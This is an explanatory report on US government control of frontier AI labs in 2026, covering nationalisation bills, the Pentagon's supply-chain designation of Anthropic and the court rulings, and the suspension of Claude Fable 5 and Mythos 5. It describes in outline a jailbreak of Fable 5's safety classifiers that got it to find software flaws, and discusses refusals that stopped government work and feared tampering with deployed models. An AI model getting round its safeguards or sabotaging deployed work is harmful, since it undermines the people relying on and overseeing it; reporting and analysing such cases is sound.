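In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that a company that does this has accepted the main premise of state control, which is that some models are too dangerous to launch like ordinary products. Accepting that premise still leaves open who should decide which models are too dangerous. The essay predicts that the labs will nevertheless stay private, like defence contractors, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, patents and the Constitution that would be slow and difficult to resolve. The main risk it identifies in the United States is that officials will do too little until a crisis, then improvise.

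### The Senate bills

Two proposals in the Senate mention nationalisation by name. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have to take part and give the department any materials it requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

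Under the programme, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to prepare options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". It would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. The Cairo Review reports the same phrase about nationalization in a draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

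The nationalisation clause would only require officials to write down options. Transferring shares or letting the president take over a lab would need another law, and the government would have to compensate the owners. The testing rules in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have a much more immediate effect, because they would give the government a legal right to the labs' most valuable secrets. A developer would have to take part in the tests to release a model, but the bill does not set a standard that the model must meet. Neither proposal has become law.

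### Whether the knowledge would leave with the staff

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to argue that a government that took one over might gain much less than it expected. Nobody has a reliable method for building a leading model. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons the researchers do not fully understand, and much of what they know is tacit, learned through practice and hard to write down. Many of the best researchers are already rich and care more about the work or the company's mission than about another million dollars.

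jhallard imagines a dispute in which the government forces a lab to remove a model's built-in refusals. The lab obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors worry that the government will take more, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats and adds layers of approval. Customers gradually move to faster competitors, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

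Some evidence supports this. Inflection switched to a different business after Microsoft hired most of its staff. Other companies have since paid billions of dollars in similar deals, which suggests that they valued the people highly. The threat of a mass resignation also helped bring Altman back to OpenAI.

Hiring star researchers is not enough either. jhallard notes that Meta offered them pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not rejoined the leading labs by early 2026. But xAI's rise shows that a new team with enough money and chips can sometimes catch up quickly.

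A government that seized a lab would also keep the knowledge that was written down. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, describes the ideas behind AI progress as spread across code, documents and messages as well as people's expertise. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because ideas scattered so widely are much harder to protect from spies than a single file of weights.

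The government could probably stop a release, or use an existing model for a few months, even if most of the researchers left. To have the best model in two years' time, it would need them or people like them. Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture would avoid a hostile takeover, but researchers would still have to accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and some would refuse.

The staff's power may not last, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research. jhallard admits that this undermines the argument. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but if 15 executives and a large number of AI systems could run it, the government could put pressure on a few people at the top, much as it does with a defence contractor. jhallard suggests that officials could eventually get workable control just by waiting, but doubts that they will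 be patient enough.

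## 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that any company selling it AI had to permit "any lawful use" of the product. Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. Within two months President Donald Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it excludes the supplier's products from them. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

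### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on use, and Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that lethal autonomous warfare might involve Claude identifying a target, deciding that it met the conditions for an attack, and launching the weapon, all independently.

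On 9 January Hegseth made the demand a general policy. In a memorandum, he told officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The heading above this instruction put "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. American agencies can already buy some personal data from commercial brokers, for example, and AI could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. He objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because Anthropic's tests had convinced the company that the model was not yet reliable enough to be safe, and a mistake could kill people.

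The Pentagon argued that decisions about military use belong to Congress, which makes the law, and to the elected president, who commands the armed forces, rather than to Amodei, whom nobody elected. It also argued that a commander cannot stop in the middle of an operation to interpret a supplier's terms. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits, but only if the military called the company for permission each time. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond the limits in its terms of use.

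The Pentagon's argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The Pentagon can test a weapon before relying on it, but people under surveillance rarely find out, so they have little chance to challenge the legality of the surveillance in court.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree, so the dispute could have ended with a cancelled contract.

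### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

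Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and three orders followed. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that military decisions belonged to the government.

1. **Trump's order, 27 February.** At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.
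2. **Hegseth's order, 27 February.** A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defence.
3. **The formal designation, 3 March.** Hegseth made the written findings that the law requires, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told them to apply the ban to contractors.

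Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, the Treasury announced it was ending all use, and the State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

The order of events later mattered in court. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, and Michael's four-page risk assessment was dated the following Monday. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

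### What the other labs accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth had said that other suppliers never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, largely by citing existing law and Pentagon policy. It also planned to run the models on cloud servers with its own safety software. After public criticism, it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April.

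In an internal message that the press obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to criticise OpenAI, but the two approaches do differ in substance. A clause that repeats the law adds few limits on the Pentagon, and Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might already be legal. OpenAI could answer that it kept some influence over how the Pentagon used its models, while Anthropic lost most of its influence.

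Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In 2018, Google employees had persuaded their company to give up a Pentagon contract, but this time OpenAI and Google kept their Pentagon work.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act gives the president a priority power, which the Pentagon routinely uses for military supplies. When an official marks an order as "rated", the supplier must fill it before ordinary orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The supplier cannot charge the government more than it charges comparable customers, and the act protects it from lawsuits by customers whose orders arrive late as a result. The president can also make a company accept an order if he finds it capable of doing the work. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

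Applied to Claude, the power could mean three different demands.

An order for a model that Anthropic already supplied, on its existing terms, would have been the easiest to defend. It would have stopped the company from leaving in a dispute, but the two limits would have remained.

A second possibility was an order for the same model without the contractual limits. This was closest to Hegseth's threat and would have given him most of what he wanted. The limits existed only in the contract, so lifting them would not have required changing the model. The government could say that it was ordering an existing product and refusing an unwanted condition. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could reply that the rule covers ordinary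 commercial matters such as payment, and that a seller should not escape the act by writing a restriction into its standard contract.

The third demand, for a new version of Claude trained to do things the current one refuses, would be much harder to justify. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could reply that the act itself requires only that a company be capable of the work. In March 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never made, but the company was already preparing to make them and so had no reason to challenge the order in court. Anthropic would probably also argue that choosing a model's values is a form of speech, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from dictating them.

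Changing a model also takes more work than changing a contract. Anthropic has to train a replacement for a deployed Claude model rather than edit it like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers then test the replacement. An order could compel the company to deliver something, but officials would struggle to tell whether its researchers had done their best.

The Pentagon never placed such an order, so these questions remain open. Unlike President Truman when he seized the steel mills, Trump would have relied on an act of Congress, and the argument would have been about how much that act authorized.

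### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two supply chain laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Congress wrote both laws mainly to address hostile interference in government technology, but their definitions differ.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
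| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Before the decision, unless national security makes it urgent |
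| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these decisions |
| Result | Judge Lin ruled the designation unlawful | The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one |

Under both laws Hegseth had to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation while the California case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. In its order, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

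### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. On section 3252, she mainly found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Congress was worried about hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component, whereas Anthropic had openly argued about a contract. She reasoned that the limits Congress placed on this power would mean very little if stubbornness could make a supplier an adversary.

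The technical evidence also weakened the government's case. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Within days of repeating his warning in court in March, Michael was warning instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. The government eventually accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

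Hegseth had also skipped steps. He said no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress left out the required explanation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth used Michael's instead, although Michael was negotiating the contract.

Three further findings went beyond the designation.

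- **Retaliation.** The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech. Hegseth and Trump had attacked Anthropic's "ideology" and "arrogance", and Michael's assessment counted its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic.
- **Due process.** Under the Fifth Amendment Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from federal work. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting first.
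- **Excess of authority.** No law let Hegseth stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government conceded this and did not defend the order.

Anthropic lost its broad claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and its claims against some agencies failed because those agencies had taken no final action. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier through the usual procedures.

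The retaliation finding is the most open to dispute. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence, and the orders did come only after the refusal. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The threat of a designation first appeared after the argument became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. That timing is persuasive, but the insults in the orders are better evidence of retaliation. Amodei's statement was itself the refusal, so timing alone cannot show whether the government was angry about the speech or the terms.

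### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In their view, the risk came from restrictions that Anthropic admitted building into Claude, so they did not need to decide whether the company might sabotage the Pentagon.

The majority held that there was "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713, whether the Pentagon used it directly or through a contractor. It reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks the company wants to prevent, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. It also cited a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would "perform as needed and intended".

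The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude before giving Anthropic a chance to respond, because the Pentagon promptly explained its reasons afterward and gave the company a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

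Lin and the majority described some of the same events very differently. In Lin's account, the dispute about the military operation consisted of one remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the Pentagon's. The majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty than to whether Anthropic had done anything wrong. This makes practical sense, because software that refuses a soldier's instruction puts the soldier in the same danger whatever its maker intended.

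Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also quotes her as saying, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show a bad motive. Her colleagues were more concerned about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

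Henderson's point about malice matters because Congress's definition lists sabotage and malicious changes, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific examples before it. Under that reading, "manipulate" means some kind of hostile interference, and the law doesn't cover a supplier that openly says what its product will refuse to do. Without that limit, the word could cover almost any change that affects how a product works.

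In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements describe different threats. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since section 4713 says "any person" where the older law says "an adversary", and courts usually assume Congress chose different words for a reason. But that change mainly widens who can pose a risk, and does less to show that an open refusal is the kind of conduct Congress had in mind.

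The majority's reading also has no obvious limit. OpenAI and Google train their models to refuse some requests too, and nobody can fully predict what any of these models will do, so a defence secretary could make a similar case against either company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

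### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to do so. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

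The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Both rulings can apply at once because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the wider ban on federal use and from Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. A defence contractor can therefore still use Claude in work for a hospital or a bank, but it must keep that work separate from its Pentagon work. Some may decide that the separation is too much trouble. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

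### What each side could do without the other

The bargaining depended on what each side could do without a deal. The Pentagon could buy from other labs, and Anthropic could sell to commercial customers. An invented example shows why the number of labs matters so much.

Suppose the best AI model is worth $100 million a year to a defence ministry, but the lab that makes it insists on a limit that reduces this value to $90 million. If the ministry refuses, it can always use an open-weight model worth $60 million. It may also find a rival lab that offers a model worth $97 million without the limit. All the models cost the same, and each rival independently has an even chance of insisting on the same limit. The ministry must decide before it knows which rivals will insist on it.

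| Comparable rivals | Chance that at least one offers its model without the limit | Average value of walking away | Ministry's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60 million | Accept the limit |
| 1 | 50 per cent | $78.5 million | Accept the limit |
| 2 | 75 per cent | $87.8 million | Accept the limit |
| 3 | 87.5 per cent | $92.4 million | Walk away |

With no rivals, the lab could insist on any limit that cost the ministry less than $40 million. Three rivals would lower that threshold to about $8 million, even though the lab's own model is no worse.

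The Pentagon was in a better position than this ministry because it had agreements with three other leading labs, and Hegseth was already confident that they would accept his terms. It could therefore manage without Anthropic, even if Claude was the best model for some tasks.

The lab in the example can also afford to leave. Suppose it makes $20 million a year in profit from the ministry and $2 billion from everyone else. Giving up its limit would cost it $50 million because some staff would resign and some customers would object. Refusing would cost it only the $20 million, so it refuses and the two sides stop working together.

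A supply chain designation changes this calculation by threatening the lab's other business, which gives the ministry leverage even without a better supplier. If the lab would lose a tenth of its commercial profit as a result, refusing could cost it another $200 million. Its decision now depends on how likely it thinks the designation is to survive a legal challenge. At 10 per cent, it expects to lose $40 million by refusing, which is still less than giving in would cost. At 15 per cent the two choices cost the same, and above that the lab would do better to give up its limit.

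Anthropic's evidence in court suggests the threat was serious. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about continuing to work with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. One partner with a contract worth millions switched to a competing model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

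Lin's injunction came 23 days after the formal designation and prevented most of this damage. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had done no harm, but Lin pointed out that the growth came after she had suspended the orders. Once a court protected it, Anthropic's commercial business gave the company a strong alternative to a deal with the Pentagon, but nobody knows how well that business would have survived the orders without an injunction.

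The Pentagon had good but imperfect alternatives to Claude. It needed months to remove Claude, and after the designation officials kept negotiating with Anthropic and discussed using its new Mythos model. Lin saw this as evidence that officials did not believe the company was a threat. A more sympathetic reading is that a product can be both valuable and unreliable, so an agency might want it on some terms and reject it on others. That would also explain how Hegseth could threaten both to ban Claude and to compel its delivery in the same meeting, but not why he tried to stop contractors from buying it for civilian work.

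If the September ruling stands, the next lab to refuse a Pentagon demand will have to assume that a designation is more likely to survive in court. A start-up that sells mainly to the government would probably give in sooner than Anthropic, because it has fewer other customers.

The Pentagon's bargaining power also depends on the other labs continuing to accept its terms. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use open-weight models that were months behind, or try the Defense Production Act. But if the labs agreed with each other on such limits, they could face an antitrust case for jointly refusing to supply a customer.

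## 2026: who decides whether a model may be released

While the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over how the military could use Claude, the company finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it decided not to sell to the public. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. By the end of June, US officials were approving users for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and had forced an Anthropic model off the market three days after its launch. The officials had no general power from Congress to license AI models, and instead used export controls and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

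### Mythos and its users

Mythos was unusually good at hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that it could find unknown flaws even in open-source programs that security experts had studied for decades, then combine several of them into a working attack by itself. This ability could help software companies repair their products or help criminals break into them.

Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which let organisations with important software look for flaws before attackers had similar tools. The 12 launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and roughly 40 other organisations got access, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic promised free use worth up to $100 million.

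By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People still had to check, report and repair each flaw, which now took longer than finding it, and until they did, attackers could still exploit it. They might have only months to do this, because a downloadable equivalent of Mythos would arrive between August and November if it followed the lag of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute measured.

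Foreign governments and companies wanted Mythos too, which caused the first trouble with Washington. Herrera and Nolan, partly citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 names. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

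No law or published procedure covered approving such a list, so the two sides may simply have disagreed about what the approval meant. The government also used the model. The Cairo Review mentions reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos changed the administration's mind about AI and national security. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. In May the White House prepared an executive order on frontier models and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it.

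Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have asked developers for access to their models up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico. The order Trump signed on 2 June asked for access up to 30 days before release. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical, so the shorter review period was probably the main concession.

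The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

1. The government tests models' hacking abilities with classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to anyone else it trusts.
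4. The developer and the government together choose those early users.

The 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage should last, no standard for a model to meet, and no penalty for a developer that does not take part. The benchmarks measure only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

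The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to deal with the backlog of repairs. The clearinghouse would check reported flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two frontier models.

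### Fable 5 and the call from Amazon

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like help with an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak, or way of getting round the safeguards, would unlock only the harmless requests in that margin. More serious jailbreaks would unlock either one dangerous behaviour (a narrow harmful jailbreak) or a whole class of them (a universal jailbreak).

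Before the launch, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software flaws that it should have refused to look for, and Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources.

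Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear who started the process. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

Amazon was not a neutral witness, since it owned part of Anthropic, sold it computing power and competed with it. But as a cloud provider it had the skill to test Fable and good contacts in Washington. The Cairo Review suggests that these advantages could make cloud companies "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI.

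According to the Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Amazon found anything and even before Fable's launch, when the dispute over the Glasswing list had already damaged trust in Anthropic. Amazon's report may have given officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already favoured.

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without further details. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, it needed government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any user abroad or any foreign national, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m.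 Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using Fable. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

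Anthropic could not have complied with the order just by asking each customer for a passport. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that many companies build AI models into their own software. If an American hospital's records system sends a request to Fable whenever a nurse writes a note, Anthropic can see the hospital's account but knows nothing about the nurse. To comply, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its staff and block some of them. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have included people it needed to fix the problem.

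A user's nationality was a poor guide to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The directive makes more sense as a quick way to get Fable off the market, which officials had asked for that afternoon.

The order's legality is doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never meant for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. A customer sends Fable a question and receives an answer, but the model stays on its servers. The order was also open to a free-speech challenge like the one over encryption exports in the 1990s.

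Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before any court ruled on them. It had sued over the Pentagon's designation in March, but it now had a worldwide product offline and had just filed to sell shares to the public. Both gave it good reasons to settle quickly, even if it expected to win.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's position. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly, and he denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. Other officials called the controls a last resort after "begging them for hours", according to a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

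A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. When it later tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

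The company ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders need to ask.

The officials' best argument is that if one company got past Fable's safeguards within two days, a more determined attacker might get much further. Only those safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, which Anthropic had publicly called too dangerous for general release. This argument holds regardless of what Amazon's researchers obtained. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had supplied the legal case against itself by describing its product as a munition.

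Anthropic could answer that the safety margin had worked, since the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work. It also doubted that any developer could make a model completely immune to jailbreaks, and said that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about this jailbreak. Officials may have had classified information that contradicted this, but their letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge.

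Neither side thought the company alone should decide. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, as long as a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei and Sacks disagreed about this jailbreak. There was no agreed test for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify blocking a release, and no agreement on who should make that judgment.

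### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday, but talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

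His letter said Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable now passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked harmless programming work more often, and some users complained that Fable had become less useful.

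Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the centre did think this of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order from the department looks even weaker.

The company also agreed to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued existing work, but overall the company, which wanted its product back, agreed to much more than the executive order had asked for.

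Anthropic also began to draft a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have avoided the June dispute, though officials would have reason to be wary of one written by the labs and their cloud suppliers.

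### GPT-5.6 and later releases

An administration official told Axios in June that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next case. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved users. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

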